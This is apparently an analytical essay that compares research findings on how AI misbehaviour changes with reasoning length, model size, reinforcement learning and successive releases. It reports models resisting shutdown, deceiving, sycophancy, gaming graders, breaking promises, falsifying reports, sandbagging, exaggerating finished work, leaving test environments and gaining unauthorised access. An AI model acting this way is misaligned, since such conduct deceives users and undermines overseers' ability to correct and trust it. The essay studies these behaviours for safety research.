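At either budget, the long attempts are twelve times as likely as the short ones to end in an unusual answer. Yet raising the budget increases the average length from 1,600 to 2,800 tokens and reduces the overall rate of unusual answers from 21.5% to 16%, because the extra room for checking prevents some attempts from going wrong. Splitting the attempts at the median length wouldn't remove this pattern, since all the attempts are at the same question.

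If the longer attempts were long because they had gone badly, they should also be less accurate, but accuracy on GPQA was about the same in the longer and shorter halves. By the arithmetic above, equal accuracy means equal total error when a model answers with a single letter. Error-incoherence can then be higher in the longer half only if the wrong answers are spread over more options or the right answers are spread more evenly over the questions. Both would happen if splitting by length selected for uncertainty rather than failure, because the model reasoned briefly when it had a ready answer, right or wrong, and at length when it had none.

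Selection is probably only part of the explanation. Hägele and colleagues point out that small variations tend to accumulate over a long sequence of steps unless something corrects them. They also cite an experiment in which other researchers artificially inserted extra reasoning. This made the model's output more variable, matching the trend seen with naturally longer reasoning. Extra reasoning may therefore add variation, while the larger reasoning budgets that companies offer also bring more checking, which reduces it.

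The evidence for the checking is limited. The companies don't publish how their reasoning budgets work, so Hägele and colleagues counted how often Qwen3's written reasoning contained the word "Wait", a common sign that a model is reconsidering. The word's frequency had no clear relation to error-incoherence on GPQA, but on MMLU, more frequent use was associated with higher error-incoherence.

They had more success with averaging. They collected 320 answers to each GPQA question from o4-mini and found that averaging several answers reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number averaged but did not change bias. For the small model in the first example, averaging ten attempts would cut variance from 0.10 to 0.01 and error-incoherence from 0.25 to about 0.03. Averaging is much less useful when a model is acting in the world, since it usually can't undo its actions and try again.

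### The same conflict in accuracy

The difference between natural length and budget appears in accuracy as well as in error-incoherence. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) found it in the accuracy of nine reasoning models on 200 logic puzzles.

To study natural length, they asked for five answers to each puzzle without mentioning a budget, then ranked the five from shortest to longest. Accuracy fell as length increased in all nine models. To study budgets, they told the model roughly how many tokens to use and insisted that it use them all. Accuracy then rose with longer reasoning in three Claude models and o3-mini and showed no clear trend in the other five.

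The reasoning is consistent with the idea that models often reason at length when they are struggling. Models worked through the clues systematically in their shortest answers, but in their longest they tried every possible arrangement and doubted their own deductions, particularly when trying to resolve a contradiction. Gema and colleagues conclude that models are more prone to overthinking when they choose their own reasoning length. If so, the extra reasoning would be a cause of the errors, and these observations can't rule that out.

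Setting a budget also changes the prompt as well as the length of reasoning, because the model is told to use every token. With that instruction, o3-mini's accuracy on the puzzles rose with longer reasoning. When Gema and colleagues instead told the models that they didn't need to use the whole budget, o3-mini's accuracy fell with longer reasoning.

Larger reasoning budgets can also lower accuracy. In another test, the prompt describes two objects, such as an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant probabilities, and asks how many objects there are. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% with longer reasoning, whether or not the extra length was requested. With five distracting statements in the prompt, the accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, dropped from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest.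 Changing its reasoning budget didn't produce a similar drop.

The budget trend helps someone decide how much reasoning to allow a model. Natural length is more useful for spotting unreliable answers after the model has produced them. Budget and natural length are not interchangeable when a researcher compares "more reasoning" with "a larger model".

### Tasks on which larger models did worse

Gema and colleagues also provide one of the few direct comparisons with a size trend. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 nine tasks from the inverse-scaling contest, on which larger models had done worse, and varied the reasoning budget. Accuracy mostly stayed level or improved as the models reasoned longer.

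All three models improved on Resisting Correction, the task of copying a sentence with its mistakes intact. o3 and o4-mini also improved on Memo Trap, the task of ending a famous quotation with the wrong word. Claude Sonnet 4 got worse on this task when reasoning was switched on, then stayed level as it reasoned for longer. Every model scored above 98% on Modus Tollens, the logic task, at every budget.

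Performance falls as models get larger but rises or stays level as they reason for longer. However, the size trend comes from older models that answered without extended reasoning, and the reasoning trend comes from newer models with different training. Several tasks were also so easy for the newer models that they had almost no room to improve. Gema and colleagues take the result as evidence that larger models and longer reasoning fail in different ways. To show this properly, a researcher would have to vary model size and reasoning length within one model family, since newer training may have removed the original problem regardless of how long the models reason.

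### Statements about self-preservation

Alignment researchers worry that an AI system might resist being shut down because it could not achieve its goals afterwards. Gema and colleagues asked models 953 multiple-choice questions about this. One question is whether the model is okay with its developers' decision to unplug it now that they have built a better assistant.

As Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget increased from zero to 16,384 tokens, the share of answers showing willingness to be turned off fell from 60% to 47%. The share rose from 72% to 76% in o3 and stayed at about 71 or 72% in DeepSeek R1. Because the researchers set the budget, these shifts can't result from sorting attempts by how well they went.

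Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to deny having any preference about its survival. With the largest reasoning budget, it often described a reluctance to stop existing, though it also questioned whether that reluctance was real or simulated. Part of the fall may come from switching reasoning on, since the prompts without reasoning told the model not to think. But the language also became more emotional as the budget grew from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

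Some of these questionnaire answers are unstable. Hägele and colleagues used questions from the same collection. In one example they show, about being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt. They chose this question because it was among the most variable, but it suggests that the fall from 60% to 47% needn't reflect a settled preference that emerges with more reasoning. The model may just be choosing one option more often.

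The result is also unusual within the study. Gema and colleagues tested the nine models on 15 sets of safety questions, covering topics such as power-seeking and willingness to accept changes to the model's goals. Most combinations of model and topic had flat or noisy trends. With so many combinations, it isn't surprising that a few had noticeable trends, and the main text includes the self-preservation questions because they showed clear patterns.

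The data don't provide a matching trend for model size, because the nine models come from different developers and generations and most of their sizes are not public. The data show that longer reasoning has opposite effects in Claude Sonnet 4 and o3, but not whether a larger model from either family would be more willing to be shut down.

### Honesty when honesty is costly

In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found that longer reasoning had a more encouraging effect on honesty. They gave models everyday dilemmas in which telling the truth has a downside. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model recommends either the honest option or the deceptive one.

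The main tests covered three sizes of Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters), two of Qwen3 (4 and 30 billion) and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. When they had to answer immediately, the models recommended honesty in about 80% of cases, and less often when honesty required a greater sacrifice. Yuan and colleagues also told them to reason for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences before answering, which made them more likely to recommend honesty. Longer reasoning generally increased the effect.

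This design also sets the length of reasoning, so it avoids the problem with natural length. But it combines the effect of reasoning at all with the effect of reasoning for longer. In many of the cases where reasoning changed the answer, asking the model to deliberate was enough to change it before the model had written a sentence. Reasoning made Google's Gemini 3 Flash more honest, but the level of reasoning (low, medium or high) made a negligible difference.

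Yuan and colleagues argue that the models don't become honest just because they find better arguments. They removed the final decision from Gemma's reasoning and asked another model to predict the recommendation from the rest. The predictions were right about 97% of the time when the recommendation was honest, but only 53% of the time, about chance, when it was deceptive.

Their alternative explanation is that deceptive answers are less stable, so almost any disturbance tends to move the model back to honesty. Rewording the dilemma, generating a new answer, and adding random noise inside the network each reversed deceptive answers more often than honest ones.

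Some of that difference is expected because honest answers are more common. If a model recommended honesty on 80% of its attempts at every dilemma, a second attempt would reverse 80% of the deceptive answers and only 20% of the honest ones, even if deception were not especially unstable. This criticism applies less to the tests inside the network, but their results vary between models. When Yuan and colleagues moved gradually from one deceptive internal state to another, Gemma's 12-billion-parameter model often switched away from the deceptive answer partway through. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen3 models never did unless the researchers added noise.

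Yuan and colleagues report that reasoning increases honesty "across scales", meaning in both small and large models. This does not imply that larger models are more honest. They tested enough sizes, at least in Gemma, to look for a trend in honesty with size within a model family, but don't report one.

The paper cites earlier research suggesting that deception increases with model size and with the amount of reasoning. Some of that research used TruthfulQA, where a model gives a false answer because many people believe it. Recommending a lie to protect a raise is a different behaviour, so models could become less truthful on TruthfulQA as they get larger and still become more honest on these dilemmas as they reason for longer.

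### Sycophancy

The evidence on sycophancy is more mixed, and much of it concerns whether a model reasons rather than for how long. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on questions with a wrong suggestion added to the prompt, such as "I think the answer might be" followed by an incorrect option. It compared the models' immediate answers with their answers after step-by-step reasoning.

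Feng and colleagues found that reasoning usually reduced sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B had answered correctly without the suggestion, the model switched to the wrong answer 38% of the time when answering immediately and 8% of the time after reasoning. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate rose from 8% to 17% with reasoning. The direction of the effect therefore depends on the model, even in the simplest comparison between reasoning and no reasoning. The researchers found sycophancy in every model they tested, but they didn't test a series of sizes from one family.

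In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) directly measured whether the length of a model's reasoning is related to giving in to a user who is wrong. They tested five commercial models on questions about images, including clocks, medical slides and mathematical diagrams. They kept the questions that each model answered correctly and then had a user assert a wrong answer. The correlation was weak, and its sign differed between models.

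That correlation is based on natural length, so it has the same weakness as the sorted attempts in the error-incoherence study. A model might write more because the user's claim disrupted its reasoning, or because it was carefully checking the image. If both happen, their effects could partly cancel and leave a weak correlation even when reasoning matters a lot.

Another experiment by Islam and colleagues suggests that the content of a model's reasoning can have a large effect on its answers, even though the length predicted very little. They took cases in which a model had given in to every kind of pressure they tried, and replaced its reasoning with the correct reasoning it had produced without pressure. They left the user's wrong claim in the prompt. On the mathematical questions, 79% of the answers became correct again, compared with only 31% on the medical images, where the answer depends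 less on a long chain of steps.

Neither study reports a trend with model size to compare with these results, and other studies report different trends. In *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, larger instruction-tuned models react less to pressure. *Internal Reasoning vs. External Control* (2026) finds that stronger models follow wrong hints more often on hard mathematics, though weaker models may be unable to build a solution around the hint. A researcher could therefore find that the trends for size and reasoning agree or disagree, depending on which studies they compare.

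The pattern is more consistent for models' control over the wording of their own reasoning, which affects how well people can monitor AI systems. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that this control increases with model size but decreases with longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning.

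## Reinforcement-learning checkpoints against successive releases

Reinforcement learning has produced the sharpest conflict between within-model and cross-model trends. During one training run at OpenAI, successive checkpoints of o3 became more likely to do what they believed their grader rewarded, even when users or developers wanted something else. But while Anthropic scaled up reinforcement learning in 2025, its new Claude releases did better and better in audits for misaligned behaviour.

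The two findings come from different developers and measure different things, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But they suggest opposite answers about what more reinforcement learning does to a model. Much of the difference probably comes from how the models were trained, since Anthropic added measures against misbehaviour between releases, while the OpenAI run contained no safety training.

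### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

Reward-seeking means acting on beliefs about what a grader rewards, even against the wishes of users or developers. It is hard to detect because a model seeking a high score behaves just like one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed, so that the grader seemed to reward something different from what the developers wanted.

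The researchers make two copies of a checkpoint. They train the first copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and academic papers. These describe a world in which OpenAI's automatic grader prefers one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers another. The second copy gets documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so neither copy has an example to imitate. Both copies then do the same coding tasks.

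Let *R* be the share of answers written in a particular style, *f*. The grader gap is

*R*(grader prefers *f*, leadership prefers the opposite) − *R*(grader prefers the opposite, leadership prefers *f*).

If the first copy uses style *f* 70% of the time and the second uses it 30% of the time, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A negative gap would mean the model sided with the leadership. Højmark and colleagues mostly report the gap in log-odds.

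The method needs documents that also describe an opposing party's preference. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and the models tended to assume that others shared it. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned that EU law favoured a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four checkpoints from early to late in the o3 run. They used three coding styles and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU regulation. Covering the six pairs of parties with these styles took 36 specially trained copies of each checkpoint. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew as training continued, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

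The pairs without the grader help rule out the explanation that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing the documents, since that should have made them more responsive to every party's preferences. The rise was clear on short Python problems and on a test about broken promises, but results were mixed on two other sets of coding tasks.

### Broken promises

The broken-promise test also provides the most direct evidence about honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it needs that tool to finish its task. Højmark and colleagues taught one copy of the model that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and taught the other the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

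| What the model believes about the grader | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| It rewards finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| It rewards honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, or from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. In a second test, where the model can avoid a penalty by falsifying reports to a regulator, the gap was also small early in training and large later.

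The two rows have opposite trends. With more reinforcement learning, the model broke its promise more often if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and less often if it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Growing reward-seeking can therefore make a model look more honest if it expects honesty to score well. The same growth in reward-seeking that looks alarming within a training run could account for some of the improvement in audits of released models, depending on how often the models recognise an audit.

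The jump from 40% to 87% doesn't show that the late checkpoint was naturally much more dishonest. The late checkpoint broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, while both sets of documents pushed the early checkpoint well below its usual rate. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made the models more honest in general. The widening gap is better evidence because it compares two copies that had read about the same subjects.

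To check that the method detects what it should, the researchers trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The gaps nearly always favoured the party that the version was trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, whose gaps slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks.

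They also tested two models that had learned to cheat on coding tests during training by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. This training raised the average grader gap on one coding style from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

These checks make it more likely that the o3 result is real, but it still comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Teaching a model false beliefs also creates a slightly different model, and the researchers didn't check broadly for side effects. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, recommends auditing checkpoints during training as well as finished models.

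### Reasoning about tests

A model can also think more about its grader without behaving worse. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, read the model's written reasoning from the same o3 run to look for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about grading or oversight that goes beyond the story in the prompt.

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is one form of metagaming. On alignment tests, the share of attempts in which the model said its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of its training tasks were about alignment. On ability tests, the share stayed at zero. Metagaming more broadly increased on both kinds of test.

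On the test about falsified reports, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so the increase wasn't simply a result of the model writing more. Incentives also mattered. In a test for sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose, the model's mentions of being evaluated increased over training when, according to the prompt, a score above some threshold would stop the model's deployment. They didn't increase significantly when a score below the threshold would stop it.

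Misaligned actions followed no such clear trend. In one test, the model fills in a private survey about the powers it would like and then has to give a safety board a copy of its answers. The rate of misaligned action started high, fluctuated during training, and ended with no significant net change. In many of the other alignment tests, the rate increased or stayed similarly high.

During the o3 run, sensitivity to the grader and talk about evaluation both rose, while misaligned action in at least one test did not. Audits of released models mostly score what a model does, so the flat trend in actions is more comparable to their results. That trend conflicts with the improvement across releases much less than the rise in reward-seeking does.

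### Other models before and after reinforcement learning

The o3 results all come from one run, so evidence from other models is useful. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models on specification gaming, which means scoring well on a task's stated measure by doing something the task's designers did not want. In each pair, the developer had made the second model by giving the first more training to reason.

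Three of their eight tests are coding tasks. In one of the others, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording a sale that doesn't count. In another, a customer service assistant has to share a link for rating its work, and the researchers check whether it leaves the link out more often with angry customers than with friendly ones. The researchers made some tests easy so that they could include weak models.

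| Before | After |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | Magistral 1.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | QwQ-32B |
| Olmo 3 32B Think SFT | Olmo 3 32B Think |

The second model gamed its tasks more often in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. These are relative increases, so a rise from 10% to 13.2% of attempts would count as 32%. Averaged across the models, the rate rose on all but one of the tests. It rose by 301% on the coding tasks and by 43% on the others.

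The Olmo pair had the smallest increase, and the next smallest was 56%, in the DeepSeek pair. The small Olmo increase makes sense because the first Olmo model had already learned to reason by imitating other reasoning models. In the other three pairs, the developer turned an ordinary model into one that reasons before it answers, so the comparison mixes the effect of the training with the effect of reasoning during the test. The Olmo comparison avoids this problem because both models write out their reasoning. However, it doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since that stage also included training on pairs of better and worse answers.

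Part of the increase may reflect greater ability. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noticed that the earlier models struggled to make progress in some of the more complicated tests, which left them unable to cheat. These models were below a capability floor, the level of ability a model needs to show a behaviour, whatever its inclination. A model that rises above the floor during training will start to misbehave even if its inclination hasn't changed.

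The effect of reasoning for longer was much weaker. Six commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all gamed their tasks more often at a high reasoning setting than at a low one, but the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model had at least one test on which more reasoning reduced the behaviour. The two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest rates with reasoning switched off. The evidence that training a model to reason increases specification gaming is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence that giving it more time to reason does.

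More reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model's behaviour worse, even without safety training. In *How Far Does Alignment Midtraining Generalize?*, Korbak, Raymond and colleagues (2026) trained a model similar in size to OpenAI's o4-mini on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. During training, they tested it with seven sets of chat prompts covering deception, compliance with OpenAI's rules, sabotage of oversight and other behaviours. As training continued, its alignment scores improved on every set except the one testing whether it would blackmail someone to avoid replacement.

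This is an important exception to the o3 pattern because it is also a within-model trend in a run without safety training. The two trends may differ because they concern different behaviours. A model that gets better at inferring what a prompt calls for will probably give more suitable answers in ordinary conversation, but the same skill can help it infer what a grader will reward. Korbak and colleagues didn't control for evaluation awareness, so they can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests.

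### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

If the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what a developer trains the model to do, then "more reinforcement learning" is too crude a measure. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a mathematical model to suggest why the variety of training tasks could matter as well as their number. (*Physics of RL* is an essay that works from assumptions and simulations, with no experiments on language models.)

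The model divides attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about the grader and those that don't. Whichever kind earns more reward becomes more common. Each kind also improves with practice, so the kind that starts worse can catch up if it improves quickly enough. Learning on one task partly carries over to others.

A trick for passing one kind of coding test may be useless elsewhere, while the habit of asking what the grader wants could help on almost any task. Suppose there are *N* tasks and practice on one is worth a fraction *t* as much on each of the others. The total benefit of practising on all of them, from the point of view of a single task, is

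1 + (*N* − 1)*t*.

If *t* is 0.05 for reasoning about the grader and 0.01 for a more specialised skill, the totals are 1.45 and 1.09 with 10 tasks, and 5.95 and 1.99 with 100 tasks. Reasoning about the grader therefore gains more from a variety of tasks, and it can become more common than the specialised skill even if the model rarely did it at first.

The result depends on the assumptions that reasoning about the grader brings higher rewards on average and that it carries over between tasks at least as well as ordinary skill does. One reader of the essay pointed out that some ordinary skills, such as arithmetic, also carry over very well. The essay also makes an assumption it calls unrealistic, that ordinary improvement at a task doesn't help a model that is reasoning about the grader. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) likewise predicts that more varied training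 favours strategies such as reward-seeking when compute is fixed.

The large rise in specification gaming on coding tasks is loosely consistent with this idea. The developers of all four pairs trained their models on mathematics and coding problems, and the behaviour spread less to other kinds of work. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues expect it to spread further if developers train on a wider range of tasks. Newer releases often have more varied training, so on this theory alone we would expect reward-seeking to rise across releases too.

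### Audits of successive releases

Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, argues that released models have instead improved. At Anthropic, where Leike works on alignment, one AI agent tries to get a model to misbehave in a simulated situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and another model scores the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved around then, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5.

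Earlier releases were more worrying. Leike recalls that OpenAI's o1 was often deceptive in tests, that o3 lied a lot and that Claude Sonnet 3.7 frequently cheated on software tests. Alignment might therefore worsen before it improves across a series of releases that starts with the first heavily trained reasoning models.

Leike calls the audits very imperfect but the best measure available, and thinks evaluation awareness explains only a small part of the improvement at Anthropic. The work on reducing misbehaviour also changed over this period. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic checked for alignment problems during training.

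Later results are more uneven. In 2026, Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security exercises that should have had no internet connection. The company acknowledged that its pre-release audits hadn't warned it of misbehaviour this serious, and it built new tests to measure similar behaviour in simulations.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) also looked for new failures. One scenario tests whether a model acting as a research assistant at a fictional AI laboratory will interfere without permission in an experiment it has objected to. Several Claude models interfered openly, but none did so secretly. The table shows these results beside those from two of Anthropic's new tests, with the models in approximate order of release.

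| Model | Severely harmful action in a security exercise | Attempt to leave a closed test environment | Open interference with an experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | – | 8 of 20 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | 13 of 20 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | 2 of 20 runs |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 5 of 20 runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | – |
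| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | – |

From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, attempts to leave the test environment fell at every step. Harmful actions in the security exercise rose and then fell, but ended above their starting level. Mythos 5 was much worse than the models before and after it. A single release trend for "misalignment" would hide these differences.

Small differences in the table don't mean much. Anthropic warns that the rates depend on details of how its auditing agent works, and Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models on 20 runs each. They also developed their scenario partly by testing it on Opus 4.5, so it may be worse at eliciting similar failures in later models. But the difference between 82% for Mythos 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1 is much too large to be due to chance across 150 runs.

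Other evidence about releases is less encouraging. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same software. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt (2026) reports from working with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 that both often exaggerated what they had done, played down problems, or stopped early and claimed to have finished. These problems were worst on long, difficult tasks whose results are hard to check.

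Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, found the models much worse in practice than Anthropic's reports had led him to expect. He suspects that the graders couldn't tell good work from work that merely looked good, so reinforcement learning rewarded both. Audits that focus on dramatic misbehaviour such as blackmail could easily miss this.

Greenblatt's account is based on experience, without measured rates or a systematic comparison with older models. It is therefore better evidence that the released models had serious problems than that the problems were getting worse. He found Opus 4.6 noticeably better than Opus 4.5 at finishing its work. But he thinks models are improving faster at making their work look good than at making it good. If he is right, some of the progress in audits could be misleading.

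### Behaviour before and after mitigation

A release trend compares finished products, whose developers have usually tried to remove any bad behaviour they found. A capabilities run like OpenAI's shows how behaviour changes before most of that work begins. This difference could explain how the two trends can move in opposite directions.

Let *u* be the rate at which a model would misbehave without mitigation, and let *k* be the share of that misbehaviour that remains afterwards. The released model's rate is

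*r* = *k* × *u*.

Suppose one release has *u* = 40% and *k* = 0.5, so it misbehaves 20% of the time. The next has had more reinforcement learning, which raises *u* to 60%, but better mitigation lowers *k* to 0.1, so the released rate falls to 6%. The released rate falls whenever *k* shrinks by a larger factor than *u* grows. Someone who studied only the training runs would therefore see the problem getting worse even though it was improving from one release to the next.

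Leike reports an example of the difference. Early versions of Opus 4 had record rates of deception, and Anthropic removed most of it before release. Fairly simple additions to training, including example answers and new reinforcement-learning prompts, reduced blackmail and similar behaviour to almost zero from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya give more exact numbers by comparing the last checkpoint they studied from the o3 capabilities run with the o3 model OpenAI deployed.

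| Test | Measure | Late checkpoint | Deployed o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying reports | Misaligned action | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Falsifying reports | Metagaming | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Sandbagging | Misaligned action | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Sandbagging | Metagaming | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Impossible coding task | Metagaming | 62.1% | 58.3% |

Falsification nearly disappeared, with *k* at about 0.007. A change that large could easily outweigh any rise during the capabilities run. A researcher who compared the late checkpoint with a released model from another company would mostly be measuring the effect of mitigation.

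On the sandbagging test, *k* was about 6, so the model behaved worse after the later training than before it. The behaviour persisted across many variations of the test, which makes it less likely to be a quirk of one prompt. Mitigation can therefore explain a falling release trend for one behaviour but fail to produce one for another. The reason falsification fell is also uncertain. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that o3 may have learned to act well for good reasons, or not to write down its reasoning about oversight.

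The closest thing to a direct comparison of the two trends comes from Anthropic, which ran the same test on successive releases and on checkpoints of recent models. The test measures biased reasoning, such as explaining away evidence that an action is forbidden or could do real harm. It has 12 simulated situations, each attempted five times, and a model grades every attempt from 1 (best) to 10.

Nearly all releases from Claude 4 to Opus 4.8 had average scores between about 4.5 and 5.9. Mythos Preview averaged 2.4, but Mythos 5, a later model, averaged about 4. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did best, at 1.7 and 1.6. During Opus 5's reinforcement learning, its average fell from about 4.4 at an early checkpoint to 1.9 midway through and 1.7 near the end. Mythos 5.1 already averaged 1.9 early in its run and improved slightly after that.

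Here the within-model and release trends mostly agree, and both show improvement. The recipe account would predict this if the training runs themselves included mitigation. Anthropic found that adding more alignment exercises to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on this test, and it suspects such changes explain the progress in its latest models. It can't be sure, because other parts of the training also changed. It also designed the test situations to bring out biased reasoning in Mythos 5 and other existing models, which might make newer models look better by comparison.

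Anthropic's training records show why developers can't rely on a single measure. During Mythos 5's reinforcement learning, the share of attempts with mild biased reasoning fell from 3.4% to 2.0%. For Opus 5, the share was 2.7% at both the start and end, yet Opus 5 did much better than Mythos 5 on the later test.

Reinforcement learning can also have very different effects depending on the quality of the training tasks, even at the same company. Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged cheating. This version carried out a simulated attack on another company's systems in 38% of runs, compared with 0% for each of the eight released models that Anthropic tested.

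### When the mitigation comes first

In o3, safety training came after the capabilities run that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied. Developers might prefer to give a model good tendencies earlier and have them survive later reinforcement learning. Korbak and colleagues tested whether this works with their o4-mini-sized model. Before reinforcement learning, they trained one copy on 230,000 fictional documents about AI systems that behave well and another on the same number about AI systems that behave badly, and they gave a third copy neither set.

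After reinforcement learning, the copies still differed in the expected order on multiple-choice questions close to the subject of the documents, but the differences were much less consistent in ordinary chat. Both sets of documents usually left the model at least as well aligned as the third copy, and on one test the documents about bad behaviour worked better than those about good behaviour. The three copies had about the same average score on tasks that required taking actions.

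This is evidence that the effects of one kind of early training mostly fade outside the situations it covers. Other early mitigation might still work, since the researchers tried only one collection of documents, and its roughly 340 million tokens may not have been enough. When comparing releases, this means that two developers can get different results from similar safety material because they use it at different stages of training.

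Developers' training recipes may also explain some of the large differences between companies. On the tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, xAI's Grok 4 gamed its tasks most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often. But Leike names Sonnet 3.7 among the models that stand out for cheating on software tests, so the rankings depend on the choice of test. The slope of a single line fitted to all the models in order of capability would depend partly on which companies made the most capable ones.

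## When pooling different model families reverses a trend

A single trend line fitted to models from several developers can show a behaviour becoming less common as capability increases, even if it becomes more common within every model family. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which an association that holds in every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* illustrates the paradox with a medical treatment. Treated men recover more often than untreated men (61% against 57%), and treated women more often than untreated women (44% against 40%). The advantage vanishes in the combined figures because women recover less often with or without the treatment, and they make up a larger share of the treated patients than of the untreated.

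### The arithmetic of a pooled slope

In comparisons of AI models, the groups are model families and capability takes the place of the treatment. Here are three invented families.

| Family | Capability of its three models | Misbehaviour rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 30%, 32%, 34% |
| B | 4, 5, 6 | 20%, 22%, 24% |
| C | 7, 8, 9 | 10%, 12%, 14% |

Within each family, misbehaviour rises by 2 percentage points per unit of capability. But across families, average misbehaviour falls from 32% to 12% as average capability rises from 2 to 8, a slope of −3.33 percentage points per unit.

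The pooled slope is the covariance of capability and misbehaviour divided by the variance of capability. Both quantities split exactly into a part within families and a part between them, which gives

pooled slope = *w* × between-family slope + (1 − *w*) × within-family slope.

Here *w* is the share of the variation in capability that lies between families. The squared distances of the nine capability values from their mean of 5 add up to 60. If every model had its family's average capability, they would add up to 54, so *w* is 54/60 = 0.9. The pooled slope is therefore

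0.9 × (−3.33) + 0.1 × 2 = −2.8.

When the family slopes differ, the within-family slope is their average, with more weight on families that have more models or a wider range of capability.

With these two values, the pooled line slopes downwards whenever *w* is above about 0.375. A researcher can change *w* by choosing which models to test. Testing only the most capable model in each family makes *w* equal to 1, which gives a slope of −3.33 and does not show that misbehaviour rises within every family.

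The same formula applies if each group is one model and the points are its checkpoints. The within-group slope is then a within-model trend, and it can be positive for every model even when the pooled slope is negative.

The result also depends on what counts as a group. Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, studies this problem in geography, where researchers average data over districts. In one simulation, two variables had a correlation of +0.35 across a map. Huang could make the correlation between zone averages anything from −0.95 to +1.00 by redrawing the borders of 20 connected zones. Model families have more natural borders than districts, but a researcher still has to decide whether Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 are one family or two.

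### Which slope to use

A researcher can't use the formula to decide which slope to believe. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson’s Paradox*, argues that the data alone aren't enough to decide, because the correct answer for the same figures can be reversed depending on what causes what.

Suppose sex affects both who takes a drug and who recovers. Sex is then a confounder, a common cause of both, and a doctor should look at men and women separately. Now suppose the same figures instead describe patients with high and low blood pressure, and the drug works partly by changing blood pressure. Blood pressure is then a mediator, a step between the drug and recovery. Separating patients by blood pressure would hide part of the drug's effect, so the doctor should use the combined figures.

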